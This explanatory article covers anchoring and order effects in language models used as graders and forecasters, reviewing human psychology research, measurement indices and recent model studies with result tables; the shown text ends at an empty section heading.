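# Anchoring and order effects in AI systems used as evaluators and forecasters

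## What are anchoring and order effects, and where do AI judges and forecasters meet them?

Anchoring occurs when a judgment moves toward a number or verdict seen beforehand, which psychologists call the anchor. In the best-known demonstration, from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up. They then asked participants to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people whose wheel had stopped at 10, and 45% among people whose wheel had stopped at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

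In another of their experiments, high school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers 1 through 8. The group that saw the numbers in ascending order (1 × 2 × 3 and so on) gave a median estimate of 512, while the group that saw them in descending order gave a median of 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman reasoned that the students multiplied the first few numbers and then extrapolated, so each student's partial result became the anchor. The gap between the groups is also an order effect, a change in judgment caused only by the order in which the same material appears.

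Both effects can arise when large language models evaluate or forecast. Companies and researchers now use them to grade text, code and the outputs of other models, and to estimate the probabilities of future events. In each case the model produces a number or a verdict, and the material it works from often already contains one.

### Two ways to test for anchoring

Most experiments follow the wheel study in asking a comparison question ("higher or lower than X?") before asking for an estimate. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, ask language models the two questions in separate turns of one conversation. For example, they ask how many fjords Norway has and whether the number is higher or lower than 2,500, and the model may reply only with "Higher" or "Lower". In the next turn, they repeat the question and ask for a figure. Malberg,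 Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, put both steps in a single prompt. In one example, the model takes the role of a marketing manager and reads a question about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87% of a budget, then must choose a share between 0% and 100%. A control version of the prompt omits the first question.

The other standard design omits the comparison and places an unrelated number before the question. In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) had some participants copy five pages of numbers between 4,421 and 4,579 while others copied words. Those who copied numbers then gave higher estimates of how many students at their university would get cancer in the next 40 years. In their version for models, Huang and colleagues first state that a slot machine stopped on 114, then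 ask for the weight of a pelican in kilograms.

In people, the evidence for anchoring is far stronger with the comparison design than with incidental numbers. Schley and Weingarten pooled 2,601 effect sizes in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* and found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which stayed large after they corrected for publication bias. Effects were smaller, or absent, for random numbers and for numbers that people saw only incidentally. A much-cited claim is that diners would pay more at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers’ Price Estimations?* reports three new studies that used the same method and found no statistically significant evidence for the claim. FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a second failed replication, in which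 a large multi-site project measured an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.30 in the original. A model that ignores a number from a slot machine may therefore still change its estimate a lot after a comparison question.

The slot-machine number is an irrelevant anchor because it carries no information about the question. An informative anchor is evidence about the answer. In a 1987 study, real-estate agents valued a house using a ten-page booklet that included its listing price, and the agents who saw a higher listing price gave higher valuations. Wilson and colleagues thought this unsurprising, since owners do not pick listing prices at random. Both kinds of anchor can affect the same evaluation. *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?*, a survey in which researchers rated papers they had cited, found that ratings shifted with both the papers'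 citation counts, which may well indicate quality, and irrelevant access codes.

Professional experience gave trial judges little protection from anchoring in one experiment, which Mussweiler, Englich and Strack describe in *Anchoring effect*. The judges, who had practiced for more than 15 years on average, all considered the same case and a sentencing demand from a computer science student playing the prosecutor. Those who considered a demand for 34 months in prison gave sentences almost 8 months longer than those who considered a demand for 12 months.

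### Two explanations from psychology

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment. People start from the anchor, move away from it in the direction that seems right, and stop too soon. In later versions of the theory, they stop at the first value that seems plausible, which lies at the edge of the plausible range closest to the anchor. For example, someone estimating the freezing point of vodka may start from 0°C, knowing that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than water, and work downward until a figure seems plausible. The theory has trouble explaining the effect of anchors that are already plausible, such as a realistic house price, because nothing then prompts any adjustment. It also implies that people in a hurry will stay closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, using four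 preregistered studies with 898 participants, and found no effect of time. In the first study, however, participants under a time limit answered faster but did not feel more hurried than the others. Röseler and colleagues would discard the current version of the theory, but they still expect more from adjustment models than from rival explanations.

The main rival explanation is selective accessibility, which holds that answering the comparison question brings to mind facts that fit the anchor, and that these facts are still easy to recall when the person makes the estimate. Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, use the Mississippi as an example: a person asked whether the river is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles may picture the whole north–south extent of the United States, while a person asked about 200 miles may picture only Louisiana. To test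 the idea, they asked participants whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres (or 25 metres), then had them estimate either its height or its width. Others answered similar questions about Cologne Cathedral. When both questions concerned the same dimension, estimates after high and low anchors differed by 1.75 standard deviations. When the dimension changed, the gap was 0.24, although the number was just as fresh in memory. The study had only 32 participants, and later attempts to confirm the theory have gone badly. FORRT's *The use of category and exemplar knowledge* records one set of failed replications from 2019, and Röseler and colleagues regard the theory as falsified. Not everyone agrees; one conference paper is titled *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring*.

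Both theories describe human memory and effort. A language model whose answers shift in the same direction need not be doing either thing.

### How a model judge produces a grade

A model judge is a language model that scores, compares or classifies outputs, a practice researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge". It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its context window is all the text it can take into account at one time, including the instructions, the item under review, any attached documents, the earlier conversation and whatever the model has written so far. From this text the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the model computes the grade from everything in the context window, a stray number in the background material can influence it.

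Token probabilities can reveal an anchor's effect even when the printed answer stays the same. Suppose a judge grading in whole numbers assigns a probability of 0.6 to the digit 4, 0.3 to 3 and 0.1 to 5. The most likely grade is 4, and the probability-weighted average is 3.8. If an anchor moved 0.1 of probability from 4 to 3, the most likely grade would still be 4, but the average would drop to 3.7.

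In pointwise grading, the judge scores one output at a time on a scale. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical setup, in which the judge receives a task, an answer and a rubric, and returns a score from 0 to 5 with a short rationale. The rubric divides the scale into bands, from "unacceptable" below 1 to "excellent" at 5, and an answer passes at 4.0. A small shift in the score changes the result only if it crosses that threshold. For example, a drop of 0.2 fails an answer that would have scored 4.1, but not one that would have scored 4.6.

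In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two outputs and chooses the better one. The prompt doesn't have to contain a number, but one output has to come first. A judge with position bias favours the answer or option in a particular position, whatever it contains.

Some systems save time and money by grading many items, such as essays, in one conversation. When the judge reaches the twentieth essay, the previous nineteen and their grades are still in the context window. The alternative is a fresh context for each item, meaning a new conversation that holds only that item and the grading instructions.

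A reasoning model, which is trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers, can also produce its own anchor. If it writes "probably around a 3" early on, it computes the final grade from text that includes that figure, much as the students' first few multiplications influenced their estimates.

### How an AI forecaster produces a probability

An AI forecaster is given a question with a deadline and a rule for settling it, such as whether a central bank will cut its main interest rate before 1 July. In a common setup, the model first writes search queries. A search tool returns news articles and data, which the system selects or summarises and places in the context window in some order, together with the question. The model then weighs the considerations in writing and gives a probability, such as 0.7. Many systems run this last step several times and average the results.

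The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over all questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the rate cut comes and 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25. The score does not depend on where a forecast came from. If a market price pulls a forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 and the event then happens, the anchor has improved the score.

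### Where the anchors come from

Hardly anyone builds a slot machine into a grading system. The anchors in working systems usually have some reason to be there.

- Revision metadata. Many systems send rejected drafts back for rewriting and then grade them again. The prompt for the new grade may include the attempt number and the prior score, that is, the score from an earlier evaluation. Kapetanovic and colleagues imitate this with a few lines that mark the answer as a revision and state its earlier score. Since accepted drafts leave the loop, every score passed along this way is a failing one, even if the rewrite has fixed the fault.
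- Previous verdicts. These include a judge's grades for earlier items in the same conversation, its first opinion of the same item, and labels that one model passes to the next in a chain.
- Example scores. Prompt writers often show the judge a few graded samples to explain how to use the scale. If all the samples scored 2 or 3, the judge has seen no instance of a 5.
- Market prices. On a prediction market, a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and trades at 62 cents implies a probability of about 62%. A forecaster that searches the web may come across the price without looking for it. This is an informative anchor, often a very good one.
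- The first search result. Its place at the top may reflect relevance, recency or merely the search engine's ranking, and any figure in it reaches the model before the rest of the evidence.

Some anchors are more informative than others, and people partly take this into account. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered study with 1,968 participants, found that anchors had smaller effects when they revealed less about the answer.

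### Sycophancy, and another meaning of "anchor"

Sycophancy is deference to a user's stated opinion. It overlaps with anchoring when the opinion contains a number. If a user writes "I'd give this essay a 9" and the model's grade rises, either effect could be the cause. A number that is nobody's opinion, such as one from a slot machine, can produce anchoring without sycophancy. The reverse can happen when the opinion includes no number or earlier verdict, as when a user praises a poem and then asks what the model thinks of it. An experimenter can separate the two effects by keeping the number fixed and changing its source, for example by presenting the same 9 as the user's opinion in one prompt and as the result of a random draw in another.

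Benchmark designers use the word "anchor" differently. To rank many models without comparing every pair, they may have a judge compare each model's answers with those of a single fixed model, called the anchor. The judge sees the anchor's answers but not necessarily any score for them.

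## How is a shift measured, and when is it a mistake?

The standard measure is the anchoring index, which goes back to Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*. They first had a calibration group estimate a set of quantities without anchors. They then took the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's estimates and used them as the low and high anchors for other participants. The index divides the gap between the two median answers by the gap between the two anchors:

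anchoring index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose the anchors are 150 and 50, and the median answers are 110 and 90. The index is (110 − 90) / (150 − 50) = 0.2, so the answers moved a fifth as far as the anchors. Ignoring the anchors gives an index of 0, and copying them gives 1. A negative index means the higher anchor produced the lower answer. Huang and colleagues report that the index usually falls between 0.4 and 0.6 in experiments with people.

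The ordinary index works poorly when the numbers span orders of magnitude. With anchors of 10 and 1,000 and answers of 20 and 100, it is only 0.08, even though one answer is five times the other. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, uses natural logarithms, so that ratios matter instead of differences:

log anchoring index = (ln answer after high anchor − ln answer after low anchor) / (ln high anchor − ln low anchor)

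This gives 0.35 for the same answers. In the first example, where the numbers are closer together, the log version gives 0.18 and makes little difference. The log version works only for positive quantities.

Both indices use the answers a model prints. An experimenter who can read token probabilities can instead compare the whole distribution of possible answers with and without the anchor. Total variation distance measures the difference as half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. If an anchor moves 0.1 of a judge's probability from a grade of 4 to a grade of 3, two probabilities change by 0.1 each, and the distance is 0.1. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

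### Losing the direction

If the anchor had moved 0.1 of the probability from 4 to 5 instead, the total variation distance would also have been 0.1, because the distance measures the size of a change but not its direction. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, used it to test six small models on 50 questions, each preceded by a slot-machine number. They checked direction separately and found that the average estimate moved toward the anchor in 82.5% of cases. But for the version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions, low anchors pulled the estimate down only 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. Owusu and Feldman accept that the distance may reflect general instability in such cases.

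Both measures used with SynAnchors, Huang and colleagues' set of 100 test questions, have the same weakness. For comparison questions, they take the absolute value of the anchoring index, because some models moved in the opposite direction to the anchors on a few questions and those negative values would have offset the positive ones. But a model with an index of 0.3 on half the questions and −0.3 on the other half gets an average absolute index of 0.3, even though its average index is 0 and it has no consistent pull toward anchors. Random variation in the medians, which would tend to cancel out if the signs were kept, also raises the average absolute index.

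For slot-machine questions, the measure is relative error, the average of |answer with anchor − answer without| / |answer without| over 100 pairs of answers. Any difference between the two answers raises it, including a move away from the anchor or random variation between two samples from the same model. A model that ignored the slot machine and answered 75 half the time and 125 the other half would have an average relative error of about 0.27, because half of its pairs would differ.

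Huang and colleagues count a question as anchored if the relative error exceeds 0.2 and a paired t-test finds a significant difference. (For comparison questions, the absolute index must exceed 0.4.) The t-test excludes most cases where the difference is only noise, but a tiny, consistent shift in either direction can still count if noise brings the relative error above 0.2. The percentages from SynAnchors therefore show how often a number changed the answer, which is a looser standard than how often it moved the answer closer to that number.

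Keeping the sign can change a study's conclusion, because absolute scores don't show the direction of a shift. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models on 30 management scenarios covering six biases, including anchoring, framing and loss aversion, and reported scores with and without the sign. The signed average was negative for every model, meaning that the manipulations mostly pushed choices in the opposite direction from people's. Only anchoring shifted choices in the same direction as in people.

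### Copying or estimating?

Owusu and Feldman gave each model nine candidate answers and measured the probability of each. For Mahatma Gandhi's age at death, the candidates ran from 64 to 79, and those two numbers were also the anchors. If the sentence "The slot machine stopped on 64" raises the probability of 64, the model may have lowered its estimate of Gandhi's age, or it may be repeating a number from the previous line. A lower estimate should also make 67 more likely. The expected value, the probability-weighted average of the candidates, falls in either case.

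The limits of the list create another problem, because the correct answer is 78 and the nine candidates average 73. A model that starts out certain of 78 and becomes less certain for any reason will spread its probability over lower numbers, which looks like a pull toward 64.

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) also puts both anchors among nine options, but labels the options with letters and shuffles them. The model can't repeat an anchor's digits directly, but it can still pick the option that matches them. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) scores every whole percentage from 0 to 100. This can show whether the values around the anchor gain probability or only the anchor itself does, although the expected value the paper reports doesn't separate the two.

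### Total effect and slope

The total effect of an anchor is the average answer with an anchor minus the average answer without one. The slope is how much the answer changes when the anchor's value rises by one unit. Either can be zero while the other is not.

In the example with anchors of 150 and 50, suppose the model would have answered 100 with no anchor. Its answers of 110 and 90 average 100, so the total effect across the two anchors is zero, while the slope is 0.2. Suppose instead that a judge gives an essay 4.5 when it sees no prior score and 4.0 when it sees any prior score, whether that score is 1.0 or 3.9. The total effect is −0.5 and the slope is zero. The anchoring index would not detect this judge's reaction, because it compares only high anchors with low ones.

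Kapetanovic and colleagues found almost this pattern when GPT-4.1 graded one piece of creative writing. The average grade was 5.00 without a prior score and 4.36 with one, but a prior score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9. On another text, a warning to disregard earlier scores flattened the slope from 0.267 to −0.007 but left the total effect about as large. A flat slope alone is not evidence of anchoring, though. Llama-3.3-70B also had one, because it barely reacted to the prior score.

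The total effect also depends on the control prompt. The plain prompt in that study lacked not only the prior score but also the revision note and the attempt number, so Kapetanovic and colleagues do not attribute the whole difference to the score. Owusu and colleagues used a closer control, which kept the slot-machine sentence but replaced the number with Xs of the same token length.

### When an answer ought to move

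Suppose a forecaster estimates a quantity at 100 and then reads an independent report that puts it at 150. If the two are equally precise, the best answer is 125. In general, each figure should count in proportion to its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors:

best answer = (own precision × 100 + report's precision × 150) / (own precision + report's precision)

If a report of 150 is three times as precise as the forecaster's own estimate of 100, the best answer is 137.5. If the 150 came from a random generator, its precision is zero and the best answer remains 100. The ideal anchoring index is therefore 0.5 for a report as precise as the forecaster's estimate and 0 for a random number. A forecaster who answers 125 is making a mistake if the 150 was random, but not if it came from an equally precise report.

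The formula assumes that the report is independent. If its writer used the same data as the forecaster, it deserves less weight, and hearing the same report again from a second person adds nothing.

The forecaster also needs to know how much evidence lies behind the original estimate. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with coin tosses, where the right answer can be calculated exactly. An observer who starts with no view and sees k heads in n tosses should put the probability of heads on the next toss at (k + 1) / (n + 2). One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give 0.5. If 12 of the next 16 tosses are heads, the first estimate should rise to 0.70 and the second only to 0.57.

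Li and colleagues used the size of such movements to calculate how many tosses a model's existing belief was worth. They gave nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, evidence from 64 tosses, so the belief should have counted for 64. It counted for between 20 and 53 when the models saw the individual tosses, and between 9 and 151 when they saw the same information as totals. Models below 64 moved too far in response to new tosses, and models above 64 did not move far enough. When three of the models reasoned in writing first, they wrote down the totals, and the figure was 58 to 67. A model can therefore move in the right direction by the wrong amount, and a study that measures only excessive movement will miss the cases where a model moves too little.

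How far a model should shift in response to advice also depends on the model. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how reliable a source must be to improve a model's accuracy, and found that more competent models need more reliable sources. A rule based on the source alone was not the best policy for any of the nine models.

Kapetanovic and colleagues chose their prior scores at random, but the prompt presented them as real evaluations, so the judge had reason to treat them as informative. Giving some weight to a colleague's score is not obviously wrong. They describe their experiment as a test of whether judgments are independent, and do not claim that models knowingly follow random values. Independence can matter even when the earlier score is informative, because a second grade collected to check the first is less useful if the second judge has already adjusted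 toward the first.

The comparison design has a similar ambiguity. Someone who asks whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords seems to suggest that 2,500 is a reasonable figure. Unless the prompt identifies the number as random, some movement toward it may be sensible.

### Source selectivity

Jhang removes this ambiguity by giving the same number two different origins. In one prompt it comes from an unrelated random-number generator, and in the other from a "reliable reference source". The difference in the model's response is its source selectivity:

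source selectivity = anchoring index for the reliable source − anchoring index for the random one

Selectivity is the index for the reliable source minus the index for the random one, and it should be reported with both indices because models that behave differently can have the same selectivity. A model with indices of 0.5 and 0 has a selectivity of 0.5, but so does a model with indices of 0.9 and 0.4, which makes a substantial error with random numbers. A selectivity of 0 can come from a model that copies everything or from one that ignores everything. Ignoring both numbers can be correct. Jhang set the anchors at 1.5 times the true value and at the true value divided by 1.5, so a model that knows the answer has good reason to disregard both.

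A model may correctly identify the more reliable source but not use that information when choosing between conflicting reports. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models conflicting reports from two sources with different track records, then swapped the track records. When asked in a separate conversation which source had been more reliable, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.8-27B each answered correctly at least 99.5% of the time. Yet the swap changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 100 percentage points, GPT-5.4's by 6.3 and Qwen3.8-27B's by 0.

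The scenarios have no single correct answer, and a model that neglects the sources' track records may be using other evidence. GPT-5.4's choices, for example, changed by 70 points depending on whether reports rested on independent observations. Qwen3.5-27B's behaviour is harder to defend, because its choices changed by 0.7 points with the track records and by 43.7 points with the order of the text.

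### Known facts and invented quantities

The question of when a shift is a mistake arises most clearly in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026), which repeats classic psychology experiments on language models. The anchoring experiment asked gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, some questions about general knowledge and others about quantities of invented commodities. Bose also varied whether the prompt identified the experiment as a study of anchoring bias, and whether it described the model as agreeable, as skeptical or not at all.

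On general-knowledge questions, the median anchoring index was 0.000 in all six combinations of these conditions. On questions about invented quantities, it ranged from 0.90 to 1.01, so the model returned the anchor almost unchanged. Bose's benchmark for people is about 0.49.

One reading is that the model has a severe anchoring bias, which appears whenever it doesn't know the answer. Bose gives equal weight to another, that using the anchor as the estimate was arguably rational because it was the only information in the prompt about an invented quantity. The choice between them depends largely on whether the number appears to be informative or random. A figure in a question normally hints at a plausible range, so repeating it is a fair guess. A random number is not evidence, even if the model has nothing better to use. Without such a number, someone who has never heard of an invented grain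 can still estimate its price from the prices of real ones.

Testing the model on questions about which it has partial knowledge would help distinguish the two readings, but Bose has not yet done this. People who know something about a subject still rely partly on an anchor, but gpt-oss-120B showed no such partial reliance.

Owusu and Feldman provide some evidence about the middle, though from much smaller models. The more probability a model assigned to its top answer before the slot-machine number appeared, the less its answers shifted afterwards. Accuracy made no significant difference once they controlled for this confidence, so confidently wrong models shifted about as little as confident, accurate ones. Under rational weighting, confident estimates should move less in response to evidence, but no estimate should move in response to a slot machine. These shifts are therefore errors,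 even though their pattern resembles sensible updating.

The gpt-oss-120B result comes from one model on one provider's service. On 3 to 4% of the invented items, the model rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude higher, which the median does not show.

### Have the models already seen the tests?

Language models learn from text that includes descriptions of the classic anchoring experiments, with their questions, anchors and results. This could distort a test in either direction. If a model has learned the correct percentage of African countries in the United Nations, it can give that figure whatever number the wheel of fortune lands on, which makes anchoring look weaker. But it may also reproduce the answers that the original participants gave, making anchoring look stronger.

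Valencia-Clavijo kept the African-countries question to check that the method works but left it out of the model rankings. The other questions asked about groups such as Asian or French-speaking countries, and some used different pairs of anchors, also 55 points apart.

Bose tested whether models act out an experiment when they recognise it. This clearly happened with Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a participant hears several people give the same wrong answer about the length of a line. On the textbook version, gpt-oss-120B went along with the group 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the experiment, and never when the name was left out. Naming the anchoring experiment changed little, which makes it less likely that the model was acting that one out, though it might have recognised the experiment without the name.

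Whether a model recognises a study is a poor guide to whether it will behave as people did. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a set of simulated human studies, includes the Trust Game, in which one player decides how much money to entrust to another. The two models compared on this game usually identified the study, but neither reproduced people's behaviour. In another study, gpt-oss-120B did not recognise the source but behaved as people had.

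New questions about real facts are useful only until models can answer them. Huang and colleagues chose questions that the models of the time could not answer correctly. In 2026, Jhang combined some of these with new questions, and in the pilot three of six model configurations answered so many correctly that Jhang dropped those configurations' anchoring tests from the main analysis.

Models can't have memorised the value of an invented quantity, but they also have no knowledge to weigh against the anchor, so Bose's result is ambiguous. Grading new material avoids both problems because the judge has the text as evidence. The experimenter can also assign the prior score at random, as Kapetanovic and colleagues did with 20 answers they had GPT-5.2 write for the experiment.

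## How far do models' estimates move toward an arbitrary number?

Huang and colleagues tested 11 language models on the 100 SynAnchors questions, of which 60 were comparison questions and 40 were slot-machine questions. Each model answered every question 100 times per condition, except that Qwen3-235B answered the comparison questions 30 times. The share of questions that met the researchers' definition of anchoring ranged from 22% to 61% across models, and was lowest for the two reasoning models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1. All 11 models came out in 2025 or earlier and are now old.

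| Model | Average absolute index | Comparison questions anchored | Slot-machine questions anchored | All questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.50 | 50.0% | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 47.7% | 67.5% | 57.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.59 | 58.6% | 36.8% | 46.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 43.3% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 63.0% | 34.2% | 51.1% |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.39 | 38.5% | 45.0% | 42.4% |
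| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48.3% | 20.0% | 37.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |

The figures for the smallest models are unreliable. Huang and colleagues excluded a question whenever a model gave fewer than 30 usable answers to it, and small models often failed to answer in the required format. The percentages for Qwen2.5-0.5B are consistent only if 2 of its 60 comparison questions were included, so its 60.5% comes almost entirely from slot-machine questions. The same calculation gives 26 comparison questions for Falcon3-7B and 29 for Phi-3.5-mini. Seven models had at least 54 included, and their totals range from 22% to 51%.

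Some of the comparison questions also have no factual answer, so moving toward the number in the prompt may not be an error. Jhang reviewed all 60 while looking for questions to reuse and found 19 of this kind, which asked about matters such as personal preferences, bargaining or compensation.

The slot-machine questions don't have this problem, and they show clearer differences between the models. The two smallest models changed their answers on more than 60% of these questions, the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 29% to 45%, and GPT-4o on 13%. The measure counts changes in any direction, so some of the small models' changes may reflect instability rather than anchoring.

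### Do larger models and reasoning models move less?

On SynAnchors, larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same developer. GPT-4o had an average index of 0.34 on comparison questions, against 0.48 for GPT-4o-mini. But size alone is a poor predictor. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are about the same size, yet Mistral-7B met the criteria on 63% of its comparison questions and Llama-3.1-8B on 38%. The models' ranking also depends on the kind of anchor, since GPT-4o-mini did worse than Llama-3.1-8B on comparison questions but better on slot-machine questions.

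The evidence that reasoning helps is weaker than it appears in the table. DeepSeek-R1 met the criteria on 19 of 60 comparison questions and GPT-4o on 22. On slot-machine questions, DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse, with 6 of 40 compared with GPT-4o's 5 of 39. The two models come from different companies, so even a larger gap would not show that reasoning caused it. DeepSeek-R1 had also drafted the test questions, which human annotators then filtered and checked.

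Results from simulated price negotiations agree with those from SynAnchors. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) told models playing the seller to use anchoring on the buyer, and found that models are susceptible to it, as people are. Reasoning models were less susceptible, according to Jhang's summary. However, an opening price gives the buyer some information about what the seller hopes to get, so it is not an arbitrary number.

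Jhang reports, however, that when Lou and Sun tested GPT models available in 2024, the stronger ones remained anchored, and neither step-by-step reasoning nor an instruction to ignore the anchor removed the effect. Huang and colleagues point out that Lou and Sun's anchors included facts and expert opinions. This makes the conflict with SynAnchors smaller than it looks. There is good reason to ignore a number from a slot machine but much less reason to ignore an expert's opinion, so a capable model could get better at ignoring the first without changing how it responds to the second.

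### Current models and a random-number generator

In October and November 2026, Jhang used paired prompts to test how the same model responds to a number attributed to a random generator and to the same number attributed to a reliable source. An earlier benchmark, AnchorBench (Borjigin and colleagues, 2026), separated plausible anchors from irrelevant ones across several ways a number can enter a prompt.

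Jhang's experiment used 50 factual questions, 30 from SynAnchors and 20 new ones, with anchors too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. A control version had no anchor. The random-generator prompts also asked whether the answer was higher or lower than the number. The model received every prompt in a fresh context, without web search or other tools.

Jhang tested five models, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort. The table gives the average log anchoring index for each when required to answer with a single estimate, with 95% intervals in brackets. The first column of figures shows how often the model could already give the correct answer in a pilot with ten other questions.

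| Model | Pilot answers known | Random generator | Reliable source | Source selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80% | −0.03 (−0.16 to 0.09) | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.56) | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 70% | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.60) | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 85% | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.18) | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.32) | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 80% | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 (−0.21 to 0.16) | −0.03 |
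| gpt-oss-120b | 40% | 0.04 (−0.94 to 0.98) | −0.02 (−0.85 to 0.49) | −0.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15% | 0.95 (−0.23 to 2.23) | −0.37 (−1.40 to 0.44) | −1.32 |

Random numbers had almost no effect on the three commercial models. Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers were on average less than 2% higher after the high random number than after the low one. When the same two numbers came from a reliable source, its answers differed by about 50%. Jhang decided in advance that an index below 0.10, or a gap of about 8%, would be too small to matter. The intervals for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort stay below that level, but the interval for Gemini at low effort does not.

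Most of these figures are descriptive. After the pilot, Jhang kept formal tests of whether random numbers had an effect for only two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b. Neither test detected an effect.

The figures for gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B are very weak evidence either way. The high and low anchors are only a factor of 2.25 apart, and the main analysis used one answer per question and condition. If a model guesses ten times as much in one prompt as in the other, for whatever reason, that question gets an index of 2.8 or −2.8. A few such guesses can swing the average of 50 questions. Qwen3-8B's true average could plausibly be zero, even though its measured 0.95 looks like the result of copying random numbers. Bose reported the median across questions to avoid this problem.

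The response to the source described as reliable is harder to judge, because its figures were wrong too. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered most of the pilot questions correctly but still moved almost halfway toward the source's figures. If Claude Sonnet 5.5 had copied the source on the 30% of questions it could not answer and ignored it on the rest, its index would have been about 0.3, not 0.49. The same calculation for GPT-6.1 Sol gives 0.2, not 0.43. Unless the main questions were much harder than the pilot questions, both models must have changed some correct answers because the source contradicted them.

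Whether that is a fault depends on how often such sources are right. A model can misremember a figure, and outside an experiment a reliable reference is rarely off by 50%. Still, the result means that a label can greatly change how much a wrong number influences a model's estimate.

The comparison between Gemini 3.8 Flash's effort settings is the closest to a controlled test of reasoning, because nothing else changed. Random numbers already had almost no effect, and more effort made little difference. The index for the reliable source was lower at high effort, 0.01 instead of 0.22. At that setting, the model may have recalled the answers better or relied more on its own. The pilot doesn't support the first explanation, because the model recalled about as many answers at either setting, but ten questions are too few to rule it out.

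These results don't show how much models have improved since SynAnchors, because the tests were too different. GPT-4o's index of 0.34 came from questions chosen because models could not answer them. The prompts didn't say where the anchors came from, and the index ignored direction. GPT-6.1 Sol scored −0.03 on questions it could mostly answer, with anchors labelled as random and an index that included direction. Any of these differences could explain part of the drop. Running GPT-4o on Jhang's prompts would be a simple way to find out.

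### Five estimates instead of one

When people make several guesses at the same quantity, the average is sometimes more accurate than a single guess. Jhang therefore repeated the whole experiment with a different response format, in which the model gave five estimates, each with a weight for its likelihood, and the software computed the weighted average.

The change had little clear effect on how far random numbers moved the models' estimates. The index changed by more than chance would explain, judged by the 95% interval, only for Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort, where it went from 0.03 to −0.01, and both values are negligible. The index rose from 0.04 to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120b and fell from 0.95 to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B, but the intervals around these changes are wide enough that either could be noise.

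A likely reason is that the model wrote all five estimates one after another in a single reply, after reading the same anchor, and averaging them cannot remove a shift they all share. The estimates also tended to be close together. For a typical question, their weighted standard deviation was between about 4% and 14%, depending on the model.

For the reliable source, the index rose in all six cases, and the interval excluded zero in three. GPT-6.1 Sol went from 0.43 to 0.48, Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort from 0.01 to 0.16, and Qwen3-8B from −0.37 to 0.60. The increase may be because a model with five slots to fill can use one for its own answer and another for the source's figure, which pulls the average toward the source, but Jhang's experiment did not test this.

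### Telling a model how many errors to find

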